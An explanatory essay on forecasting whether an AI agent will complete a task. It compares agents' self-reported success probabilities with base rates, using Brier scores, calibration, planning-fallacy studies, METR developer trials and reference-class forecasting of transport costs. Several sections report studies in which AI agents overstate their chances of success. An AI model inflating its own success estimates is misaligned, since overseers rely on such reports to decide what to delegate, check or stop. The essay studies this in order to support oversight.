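# Base rates versus agents' own estimates for predicting whether an AI agent will complete a task

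## The forecast an overseer needs and how to score it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and chooses its next action based on the results. Before giving an agent a task, an overseer has to judge how likely the agent is to complete it correctly. The overseer can use the agent's own estimate of its chance of success or look up how often similar attempts have succeeded. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of estimate for human plans since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

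### One task, two forecasts

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who needs to fix an error in an authentication service. She is the overseer, meaning the person or system that decides whether to delegate a task, check the work or stop it. She can give the task to a coding agent and accept the result, give it to the agent and review the result, or do it herself. The chance of success needed to justify each choice depends on how much a failure would harm her and how much work a review would take.

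An overseer asks an agent for the chance of success and gets 72%. The issue is well defined, the error message points to the problem, and the fix follows patterns already in the code. Partway through the work, a second agent puts the chance at 78%. A third agent reviews the finished patch and gives 92%. A fourth, told to look for faults, gives 85%, but the patch fails.

Each of these figures is a self-report, the probability of success that an agent states for its own attempt. The term is slightly loose here because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the agent's model rather than the agent itself.

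The engineer could also have consulted agents' success rates on similar tasks. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that mostly require changes across several files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. If her bug is anything like those tasks, these rates suggest that an agent's chance of fixing it is about one in three or lower, less than half of what the first agent told her.

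A base rate and an agent's own estimate rest on different evidence. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) calls evidence about the particular case singular information, and knowledge of how similar cases turned out distributional, or base-rate, information. When a publisher forecasts the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and sales figures for novels in general are distributional information.

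In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls working with a team on a school textbook about judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long they would need to submit a finished draft, and their answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though his own estimate minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on other teams a fluke, and rests his case for such forecasts on general grounds.

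The team's two-year estimate was an inside view, a forecast built from the details of the case at hand and its plan. Fox's recollection supplied an outside view, a forecast built from how similar past cases turned out. The past cases a forecaster treats as similar form the reference class, and the share of them that succeeded is the base rate, which was 60% in Fox's rough survey. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that the inside view leads to overly optimistic forecasts because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

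In the coding example, the 72% is an inside view, and the 35% is an outside view whose reference class is one model's attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The agent usually takes the inside view and the overseer the outside view, but an agent with access to its own record could take it into account, and an engineer can form an inside view by reading the bug report. *Inside Outside View*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, notes that the possible meaning of "outside view" has expanded beyond an estimate from a class of similar cases, but only an estimate of that kind gives a base rate.

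### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity that a self-report should track as

P(the agent succeeds on task t | I)

where I stands for the information available when somebody asks. Before the work, I holds the task description and whatever the agent can learn by reading the existing code without running or changing it. The overseer can use this estimate to decide whether to commit resources at all. During the work, I also includes the steps taken so far; Kaddour and colleagues asked at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. An estimate that fell reliably when a run was going wrong would let the overseer stop early or call in a person. After the work, I includes the proposed solution, and the overseer has to decide whether to accept it or send it for review.

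Estimates made during the work need a precise target, because "is this going well?" could refer to the latest step or to the whole job. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the whole job, because several different actions may be right at any given step of a long task and only the final outcome gives a clear label. At step t, the agent's stated confidence should match P(Y = 1 | hₜ), where hₜ is everything that has happened so far and Y is 1 if the episode ends in success and 0 otherwise.

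Later estimates should be better because they draw on more evidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment, and found that later estimates were better for all eight. But even the estimates made after the work were generally too high.

A simple base rate does not change while the agent works. An overseer who wants an outside view at the halfway mark needs a record of how past runs looked at that point and how they ended.

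### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks that get a 70% forecast succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

It is easy to produce forecasts that are calibrated but don't separate successes from failures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A base rate is a forecast of this type. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) observes that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of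 it (meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated), but that many people would agree it is not very informative. An overseer's base rate is calibrated only if it matches the true success rate for the current tasks.

An agent's estimates can be badly wrong as probabilities and still separate successes from failures without error. This would happen if an agent stated 95% for every task it will complete and 85% for every task it will fail. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather-forecasting specialists, makes the same point about resolution, which is closely related to discrimination. It says a forecasting system can have resolution even when its forecasts are wrong, as long as it separates one type of outcome from another.

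An overseer with a hundred tasks to assign needs calibration to know how many will fail, and discrimination to know which ones to check.

### The scoring measures

For N tasks, let fᵢ be the forecast probability that the agent completes task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

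AUROC = P(f for a random success > f for a random failure) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means the forecasts perfectly separate completed tasks from failed ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so adding ten percentage points to every forecast would leave it unchanged.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. One sorts the forecasts into groups of similar size of probability, compares the average forecast in each group with the share of tasks that succeeded, and averages the gaps:

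ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |oₖ − f̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tasks in group k, oₖ is their observed success rate and f̄ₖ is their average forecast. A perfect score is zero, but the score depends on how one groups the tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that a model can push it towards zero by predicting the overall success rate every time.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still barely distinguish successes from failures. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches, Kaddour and colleagues found that its estimates had an ECE of 0.42. Recalibration, which corrects stated probabilities using a rule fitted to past outcomes, reduced this to 0.01. The AUROC of the same estimates was 0.58, a little better than guessing. This kind of recalibration cannot raise the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts, because it leaves that order unchanged.

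The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised his score for the US Weather Bureau, where he worried that forecasters would shade their forecasts to suit the scoring system in use. The score is strictly proper. As Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, this means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what he or she believes.

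An overseer will rarely find published calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration results.

### What a constant forecast scores

The base rate gives every task in a reference class the same probability, so it helps to know what any constant forecast scores. Let the true success rate be p and let the forecast be q every time. A share p of the tasks succeed, and each of those costs (1 − q)². The remaining share, 1 − p, fail and cost q² each. The expected Brier score is therefore

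p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding and subtracting p² gives

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term does not depend on the forecast. It is largest when half the tasks succeed and zero when all or none do. The (q − p)² term is the penalty for a forecast q that differs from the true success rate p, and it is zero when q = p. An accurate base rate is therefore the best constant forecast.

Suppose an agent attempts 10 tasks and completes 3. If it forecast an 80% chance of success every time, its Brier score is 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46. An overseer who forecast 30% every time scores 0.21, where lower is better. Neither forecast distinguishes the three successes from the seven failures, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that proper scores in general rate some constant forecasts better than others, even though all constant forecasts are equally unskilled. Beating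 the agent's 0.46 is therefore not evidence of skill. They suggest crediting a forecast with skill only when it beats the best unskilled forecast, which here means scoring below 0.21.

Brier's own example happens to have the same proportions, with rain on 3 of 10 occasions. On today's scale, a constant forecast of 30%, the base rate, would score 0.21, and a constant 20% would score 0.22. The 10 actual forecasts in his table, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.095, less than half the score of the constant 30% forecast, because the forecaster could tell wet occasions from dry ones. Brier's published figures are twice as large (0.42, 0.44 and 0.19) because his original formula counts rain and no-rain separately.

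### Splitting the score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these effects. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the tasks by the forecast they received, let fₖ be the forecast shared by group k, and let o be the success rate over all tasks. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − fₖ)²

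resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability, despite its name, is an error term. It is zero for a calibrated forecast and grows as the stated probabilities depart from the observed rates. Resolution lowers the score, and it grows as the groups' success rates move away from the overall average. Uncertainty depends on the tasks, not the forecaster. When forecasts take many different values, they have to be merged into wider groups, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score.

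Siegert also shows that each term is a difference between two scores that can be computed directly. Reliability is how much the forecaster would improve its score by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed for it. Resolution is how much better those corrected forecasts score than the base rate.

On the same 10 tasks, a more informative agent might estimate a 90% chance of success for five, including the three it completes, and 60% for the other five, all of which it fails.

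| Forecast for the 10 tasks | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% every time (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for five tasks, 60% for five | 0.225 | 0.09 | 0.345 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| The same, corrected to 60% and 0% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The forecasts from the agent that gives 90% or 60% contain useful information about the tasks, but they score worse than the base rate because they are so inflated. Once corrected, they easily beat it. But the correction in the table uses the outcomes of these same tasks. A real overseer would have to learn the correction from earlier tasks and would do less well.

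The base rate of the tasks at hand scores exactly the uncertainty term, so a self-report beats it only when the self-report's resolution is larger than its reliability error. Much of the disagreement over what an overseer should do is about the likely size of those two quantities. One position is to replace the self-report with the base rate, on the view that agents' overestimates add more error than their knowledge of the task removes. Another is to rely on the self-report, because the agent has examined the particular task and a past success rate contains no information about it. A third is to adjust one number using the other, for instance by starting from the base rate and moving towards the agent's estimate only as far as its past accuracy warrants, much as Kahneman and Tversky proposed for the intuitions of human experts.

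## The case for replacing self-reports: the planning fallacy and statistical prediction

The argument for replacing an agent's estimate with a base rate comes from research on people, who keep making over-optimistic plans despite long experience of falling behind schedule.

### Why plans look safer than they are

Kahneman's textbook team had both its members' own estimates and a forecast based on other teams' records. *The outside view*, a teaching chapter on forecasting, recounts that the members' guesses all fell between 18 and 30 months, but this close agreement did not show that they were accurate. When Kahneman asked Fox how the team compared with the others he remembered, Fox rated it slightly below average, so nothing about the team justified a better forecast than the others' record. The team continued anyway, and nobody ever used the book.

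In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky called this error the planning fallacy: people expect their own project to go better than similar projects have gone, even when they know the record. Their explanation is partly arithmetical. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. If there are n possible obstacles, independent of one another, and obstacle i has probability pᵢ, then

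P(no obstacle) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a project faces 20 independent obstacles, each with a 3% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all of them is 54%. A planner who thinks of only five will estimate 86% and consider that cautious. The record of similar projects reflects all 20, including the ones nobody could have named beforehand.

Kahneman and Tversky believed that adding a safety margin to a plan rarely helps enough, because the original estimate acts as an anchor and the corrected figure stays too close to it. They also thought that wishful thinking could not fully explain why people underestimate time and cost, since people do so even when they are penalized for it. Knowing a project in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can make the problem worse by making the project seem unique and its predecessors irrelevant. An agent that has just read the code and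 drawn up a plan may be in a similar position.

### What students predicted and what they did

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which reports five studies with university students. In the first, the researchers telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three completion dates: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The 33 who finished took 55.5 days on average, and the other four had still not submitted two semesters later.

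| Assumption | Average prediction (days) | Students done by then | Average size of error (days) | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% | 22.6 | 0.77 |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% | 28.2 | 0.73 |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% | 23.2 | 0.72 |

Fewer than half the students finished by even their worst-case date. But their predicted and actual finish dates were highly correlated, so the estimates were a good guide to which students would take longer, even though the dates were far too early.

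The second study is closer to an agent's self-report because the students also stated a probability. Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name tasks they intended to complete in the coming week, predict when they would finish, and say how certain they were of meeting that prediction. For academic work, the students were 74% certain on average, and 37% finished on time. For other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, the figures were 70% and 43%. To test whether half-hearted answers or a wish to impress explained this overconfidence, the researchers told some students that the study would check their accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic.

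These figures are enough to estimate how much overconfidence worsened the students' Brier score. With an on-time rate of p = 0.371, a forecast equal to the base rate scores p(1 − p) = 0.233. The students' average overstatement adds (0.741 − 0.371)² = 0.137. Their certainty had a correlation of 0.29 with finishing on time, which lowers the score by at most 0.29² × 0.233, or about 0.02. Their ratings therefore cannot have scored better than about 0.35.

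Nobody knew the 37% in advance. But in a separate classroom survey, students told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about 68% of their previous projects later than expected, which implies an on-time rate of about 32%. A forecaster who ignored everything about the students and their tasks and predicted 32% each time would have scored 0.236. A crude survey figure would therefore have easily beaten the students' own estimates, which is the case for replacement at its most favourable.

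### Getting forecasters to use the past

In a third study, 78 students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work and how it would go. Only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience, mostly successes. The students were 84% certain of finishing by their predicted time, but 44% did. This time their certainty had no significant relation to whether they succeeded.

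When the researchers asked, most participants could remember missing an earlier prediction. They tended to blame these failures on temporary circumstances specific to that project, more than when they explained a friend's lateness, and a past failure explained this way gives no reason to expect another.

In the fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tried to make students use their past record when predicting. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and had the computer log when they finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had usually finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen.

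Recalling the past did almost nothing on its own to reduce the students' optimism. The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, and the recall group predicted 5.3 and took 6.3. Only the students who had to connect the past with the present task avoided this optimism, predicting 7.0 days and taking 7.0. Of these students, 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of the control group.

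Yet individual students' forecasts in the third group were no more accurate than those in the control group. They were off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the control group, because some students had become too pessimistic while others stayed too optimistic.

In the same study, replacing the students' predictions outright with their remembered record would have made the error larger. The students remembered finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial several days before it. Their own predictions were too early, but a forecast based on that record would have been too late by a larger margin. Buehler and colleagues could not tell whether the students misremembered or the tutorial was unlike their earlier assignments.

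### Forecasts by observers

An overseer might avoid the planning fallacy because she isn't doing the work herself. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their fifth study by asking 123 other students to predict when members of the control group would finish the tutorial. The observers saw the person's own prediction, along with his or her thoughts about the task, memories of past assignments, or both. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past when explaining their forecast, compared with 2% of the people doing the task.

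On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days and the people doing the task predicted 5.5, while the actual time was 6.8. The observers overestimated by slightly more than the others underestimated, and their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Even observers who saw only the person's plans predicted 8.0 days, so past results cannot be the only reason for their caution. Observers also thought about obstacles about four times as often as the people doing the task. In 2012, Buehler and co-workers found that people who pictured a task from a third-person viewpoint considered more possible setbacks.

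Researchers have since found that people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take, according to *Backward planning*, a later paper on whether planning backwards from the goal makes predictions more realistic. People seem to underestimate their own completion times fairly consistently, but their errors are much less consistent in direction when they forecast somebody else's.

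### Formulas against experts

A second body of research compares expert judgment with statistical rules. The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with a book on clinical prediction, such as forecasting how a patient will fare. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information about a case and reaches a conclusion informally, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to turn the information into a forecast.

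Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised 136 studies comparing expert (clinical) judgment with mechanical prediction across many kinds of outcome. They found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Grove and four co-authors published the full meta-analysis of this research in 2000. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts did better in no more than 5% of the studies. Reviewers generally attribute experts' weaker performance to how they combine information, since they seem to be good at collecting it. Meehl allowed an exception for a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

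This is strong evidence against leaving the final number to an expert's intuition, but weaker evidence for using a plain base rate. Most prediction formulas take in facts about the case, so unlike a base rate they can separate likely successes from likely failures. The closest equivalent for an overseer would be a formula that predicts an agent's success from features such as the length of the task and the number of files it involves. Consistent with Meehl's argument, the formula could also include the agent's own estimate.

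More recent medical evidence also suggests that experts are weak mainly in calibration. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with statistical models for predicting patients' outcomes. The models had a median AUROC of 0.73 and the clinicians 0.71. Of 124 direct comparisons of discrimination, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models did better on it. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the small differences deserve little weight. Still, the pattern resembles that of the thesis students, whose predicted dates roughly tracked who would be slow but were much too early.

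### Developers and their AI tools

A trial by the research organisation METR gives an overseer reason to hesitate before replacing an agent's biased estimate with her own reading of the task. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could decide whether and how much to use it.

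The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts, who could earn money for accuracy, were further off. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

As with the students, the developers' forecasts correlated with actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They could tell long tasks from short ones but got the direction of AI's effect wrong. They still got it wrong after doing the work, perhaps because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken under the other condition. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown, since a developer who overrates a tool will use it where it doesn't help.

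The trial measured time, not whether an agent completed a task, and the developers usually used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from experienced developers on mature projects. An overseer who can run a test suite gets clearer feedback than these developers did, and might learn faster. Still, the trial shows that skilled people can use AI for many hours and badly misjudge how much it helps.

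METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it warns that developers' own estimates of the gain "can be quite unreliable".

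Those estimates have become very large. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group of how much more valuable their work had become. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the earlier trial and correct for it, though they may also be correcting too much or doing different work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, reports a similar pattern across a wider set of studies. The gains look strongest where researchers asked people for their impressions, while objective measures include more neutral and negative results.

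### When the argument carries over to AI agents

An overseer's records may not match the tasks ahead, and the base rate then needs a larger advantage to be worth using. If her records give a success rate of q and the true rate on the new tasks is p, the base rate scores better than the agent's estimate only when

reliability − resolution > (q − p)²

The left side is how much worse the agent's estimate scores than an accurate base rate. For the students' academic work in the second study, it was at least 0.117, so a base rate that was off by up to 34 percentage points would still have scored better than their stated certainty.

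The left side stays large only if the agent's bias persists on new tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, which favours replacement. But most of the models could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, and some became less overconfident after experiencing failures. For models that learn this way, a base rate could soon be the worse forecast. The human studies also can't establish whether an agent will overestimate or underestimate. People underestimate how long their work will take, whereas the language models tested in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) overestimated it by a factor of four to seven. An overseer therefore has to measure the bias of the agent she uses, on the quantity she cares about. If that bias is nearly constant, she could subtract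 it and keep whatever the agent knows, which is a reason to try adjusting the estimate before discarding it.

The right side stays small only if the record is complete and the past tasks resemble the new ones. Fox's recollection was useful because it included the teams that never finished. A log that omits the runs an agent abandoned will overstate its success rate. Selection can distort even a complete log. The developers in METR's second trial held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. Similarly, if an engineer delegates only the bugs she expects an agent to fix, her log will show the success rate for those bugs, which may be much too high for the next one she considers delegating.

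## Reference-class forecasting in infrastructure projects: method and record

Governments that pay for railways and roads have a problem much like the overseer's. The people who want to build a project estimate its cost, and nobody learns the true cost for years. In 2003 the British Treasury told officials to correct such estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport then hired Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Aalborg University, to work out how large the corrections should be. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), the resulting guidance, was the first practical use of reference-class forecasting, which corrects a project's estimate using the distribution of outcomes in its reference class.

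### From past overruns to an uplift

The forecaster starts by collecting finished projects similar to the planned one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) asks for a class broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that its members are comparable. The Department's classes were fairly broad. Its rail class combined metros, light rail, conventional lines and high-speed lines because statistical tests had found similar risks of overrun among them. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) write that 20 to 30 projects are enough to start with. The Department had 46 rail projects and 172 road projects.

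Next, the forecaster calculates the overrun of each past project i, after removing inflation:

xᵢ = (actual costᵢ − estimated costᵢ) / estimated costᵢ

The estimate here is the budget at the time of the decision to build. Sorting the overruns from smallest to largest gives F(u), the share of past projects whose overrun was no more than u. The funder then chooses r, the risk of going over budget that it will accept. The uplift is the smallest u for which

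F(u) ≥ 1 − r

and the corrected budget is

estimate × (1 + u)

Flyvbjerg gives these average overruns, along with the uplifts that the Department adopted in 2004:

| Project type | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 15% | 32% |

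The average overrun is larger than the 50% uplift in every row because a few projects with very large overruns raise the average but barely change the median. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over the 70 years his data covered.

If planners estimate that a metro line will cost £300 million, a funder willing to accept a 50% risk of overrun would add 40% and budget £420 million. To reduce the risk to 20%, it would add 57% and budget £471 million. For a 10% risk, the rail uplift is 68%, which gives £504 million. (Flyvbjerg's version of this example gives £504 million for the 20% risk, apparently by using the wrong uplift.) He suggests the 50% level for a funder with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. A city building one metro line with no other money to draw on should choose a lower risk of overrun.

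In the British version of the method, the uplift multiplies the planners' own estimate, so it bypasses human judgment less than Flyvbjerg's description suggests. A railway that planners expect to cost twice as much as another still gets twice the budget. The Department therefore keeps what the planners know about the particular project and corrects their usual error. For an agent, the closer equivalent is recalibrating its self-report rather than replacing it with a base rate.

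Flyvbjerg would allow planners a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the past projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that optimism can return at this step if the evidence isn't objective.

The 2004 uplifts came from limited data. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the original rail class with a larger one from 2016 and found that overruns in the larger class were lower at the 40th percentile and higher at the 80th, so the original class had understated how much overruns vary among rail projects. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) updated the data behind the original guidance. According to the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the new research covers delays and benefit shortfalls as well as costs,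 and compares outcomes with estimates made at different approval points.

Those approval points matter because estimates change as planners learn more. Flyvbjerg measured overruns from the final decision to build. But the Department's appraisal guidance applied the 40% rail uplift earlier, while planners were still choosing between options, and cut it to 6% once they reached detailed design. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say the data don't support a figure that low.

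### The Edinburgh tram

In October 2004 the engineering firm Arup made the first recorded forecast with the new uplifts, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company set up by the city council, put the base cost of Line 2 at £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism. Arup, which was reviewing the plan on behalf of the Scottish Parliament, applied the Department's rail uplifts to the base cost instead. This gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance, compared with the promoter's £320 million. Arup thought its figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for plans at a later stage.

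Nobody can score this forecast directly, because the line that opened was not the Line 2 that Arup had reviewed. In December 2007 the council approved a different route, Phase 1a, from the airport to Newhaven, at a cost of £498.1 million. The planners expected to open it in early 2011. Trams began running in May 2014 on a shorter route that ended in the city centre, at a final cost of £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after inflation.

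The report for the public inquiry traces how the planners' allowance for optimism shrank. The planners had classed the tram as a standard civil engineering project, for which the recommended uplift was 44%, based on data from just three road schemes. In 2005 they reduced the uplift to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. By the following year they had dropped it and were relying on a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they judged the likelihood and cost of each possible problem and had a computer try many combinations. In 2007 they concluded that a 15% allowance gave them 90% certainty of staying within budget. According to the Department's rail data, the same certainty required an uplift of 68%.

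The guidance at that stage required an allowance equal to the average simulated risk plus the 6% uplift, and the planners argued that theirs was larger. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this for the whole scheme, including a second phase that the city never built, and found that the planners had allowed £51.6 million when the guidance required £72.6 million. Even the larger sum was less than 14% of the base cost. Following the guidance would also have left the project far short of money, because the officials who wrote it had also assumed that detailed study removes most of a project's risk.

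The tram's 52% overrun was ordinary for the rail class, falling between the 40% uplift for an even chance of staying within budget and the 57% uplift for an 80% chance. On the approved £498.1 million, a 52% overrun brings the total to about £757 million. The 57% uplift would have covered this with a budget of £782 million, but the 40% uplift would have given only £697 million.

This comparison probably makes the method look better than it was. The £498.1 million was for a longer line than the city got, so the overrun on the planned route would have been larger. The result also depends on which estimate the forecaster multiplies. Arup had applied the uplifts to the base cost, before any contingency. Applying them to Phase 1a's base cost of £449.1 million gives £705 million at the 80% level, which would have been too little.

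The rail class also contained no information about what would go wrong in Edinburgh. In February 2009, a week before track-laying was due to start on Princes Street, a major dispute broke out between the council's company and its contractor, amid claims that the contractor wanted another £50–80 million. The council could have used an uplift to decide how much money to set aside, but it would have had to look closely at the contract to prevent the dispute.

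### How accurate the forecasts have been

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which predicts a project's final cost and finishing date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

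*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 studies, describes this comparison as a test on one construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes for it, ranging from construction projects in general to the finishing of offices. The method performed best only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. It was also the most stable, which is unsurprising because its forecast stays the same throughout the work. Batselier and Vanhoucke later combined the two approaches in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (2017), using 23 completed projects. Cantarelli and colleagues consider such combinations promising but see no firm evidence for them yet.

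*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the largest test of the British policy. It covers 39 British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, each costing more than $100 million. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in a Treasury review of projects from before the policy.

Much of this fall could come from the higher estimates alone. If a project estimated at £100 million costs £138 million, raising the estimate to £131 million reduces the overrun to about 5% without saving any money. That is still a success for the method, which is meant to make budgets realistic. But the two groups of projects also differed. The Treasury had reviewed 50 large public projects of several kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which overran by much less than railways in Flyvbjerg's data. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which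 she thinks included many of the worst.

Her comparison with the United States avoids some of these problems. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 24 of their 39 projects (62%) did. If the true chance were 50%, a result at least that good would occur about one time in ten, so the British record is consistent with good calibration. American planners used Monte Carlo simulation and aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget. That shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.002), although the two countries may differ in other ways that affect costs.

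The British budgets were still poor guides to individual projects. One came in 58% under budget and another 176% over, and the standard deviation was 40 percentage points. An uplift moves every estimate in a class by the same proportion, so it can improve calibration but doesn't help identify which projects in the class are more likely to overrun.

The Department for Transport's own rail research also found that its estimates were reasonably accurate overall. *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that costs rose by an average of only 7% across project stages once the uplifts and contingencies were included.

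A Danish programme to replace all the signals on the national railway network went much worse. The railway authority had used reference-class forecasting to set the budget, and in January 2009 parliament granted it 23.6 billion kroner. The authority later announced that it would spend its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and reduce the project's ambitions. Themsen (2019), who followed the programme in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate. He argues that estimates always come from many people and tools, each with its own biases, so trying to remove bias with a technique is futile.

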